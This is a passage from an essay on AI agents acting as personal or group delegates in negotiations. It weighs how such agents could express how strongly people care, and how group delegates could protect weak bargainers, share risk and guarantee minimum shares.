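Supporters of personal delegates often start from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, argues that AI is removing the cost of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements, and hopes that agents will become people's "faithful representatives".

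For Krier, the main advantage of such agents is that they can express how strongly people feel. A vote or a general rule treats a mild annoyance and a serious harm alike. In his example, an agent acting for the parent of a child with asthma asks a high price for letting diesel trucks use the street. A truck's agent then either pays or sends the truck another way. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, everyone's agents drop their price at once. Similarly, an airline that cannot tell a life-threatening allergy from slight discomfort must now apply one rule to all passengers, while agents could negotiate an exception for those who need it most.

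Personal delegates can also take account of how strongly people care about each issue without comparing one person's feelings with another's. Suppose C and D disagree about forests and prisons. Forests make up 90 percent of what C cares about in the dispute and prisons 10 percent, while for D it is the reverse. Each gets 50 percent of what they want if they meet halfway on both issues, but 90 percent if C decides on forests and D on prisons. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that when several issues are open at once, the Nash solution tends to settle each issue in favour of the view for which it matters more, relative to that view's other concerns.

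Another reason to give each person a delegate is that people who seem to share the same values may disagree on the very questions a group delegate would have to decide. Forethought points out that even two classical utilitarians, who both want as much happiness as possible, could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. It expects such differences to grow as people reflect with the help of different AI advisers. A single delegate for "the utilitarians" would have to choose one version of utilitarianism or a compromise that few of them wanted.

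These advantages depend on delegates knowing their clients well. *The Coasean Singularity*, an economic analysis of markets with AI agents, predicts that users will weigh the quality of decisions against the effort they save. Busy people may therefore accept a delegate that represents them only roughly. Prices also reflect wealth as well as how strongly people feel, since a rich person may pay more to avoid a slight nuisance than a poor person can pay to avoid a serious one. Krier would therefore settle commercial matters such as delivery routes by payment, but give everyone an equal vote on matters such as the character of a neighbourhood. An equal vote protects the poor but doesn't show how strongly each person feels.

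### The case for group delegates

The best argument for group delegates is that they protect people whose bargaining position alone is too weak for a better negotiator to fix. One resident of a poor district has little influence over a factory that wants to increase its emissions, however good their agent is, because the factory may not need that person's consent. Krier imagines 10,000 residents naming a joint price instead. If the factory needs their agreement as a group, they can win a larger share of what the extra emissions are worth to it. But if they are poor and urgently need money, they still have a weak fallback and may settle for less than a rich district would.

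Groups can also speak for large numbers of people who each have only a little at stake. When a few homeowners block a building project, many others face higher rents and longer journeys, but few of them would find it worthwhile to object alone. Krier suggests that agents could add up these losses and make the homeowners pay for them.

Group delegates can also share risk. A person may not know in advance whether the majority will support their values, whether others will want what they own, or whether someone will try to extort them. A group that agrees on a sharing rule beforehand can compensate members who turn out unlucky, while separate delegates would have no reason to do so afterwards. This is the argument for unions as insurance, and it does not depend on differences in negotiating skill.

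Such protection has a downside if the group ignores what its members want, as Brazilian unions did before they gave more weight to women's priorities. But a group delegate can treat members differently. In Krier's example of a street, each owner privately tells the software the least they would accept, and can still refuse to sell.

A group could also guarantee each view a minimum and leave personal delegates to negotiate the rest, much as European sector agreements set wage floors and let individuals bargain for more. The minimum would take few resources for views that are easy to satisfy, and Forethought recommends giving such views at least a small share. In the land example, a guarantee of 20 units would satisfy A completely and leave 80 for B. No feasible minimum would come close to fully satisfying a view like B's, which always benefits from more resources, so B would still depend mainly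 on what its own delegate could negotiate.
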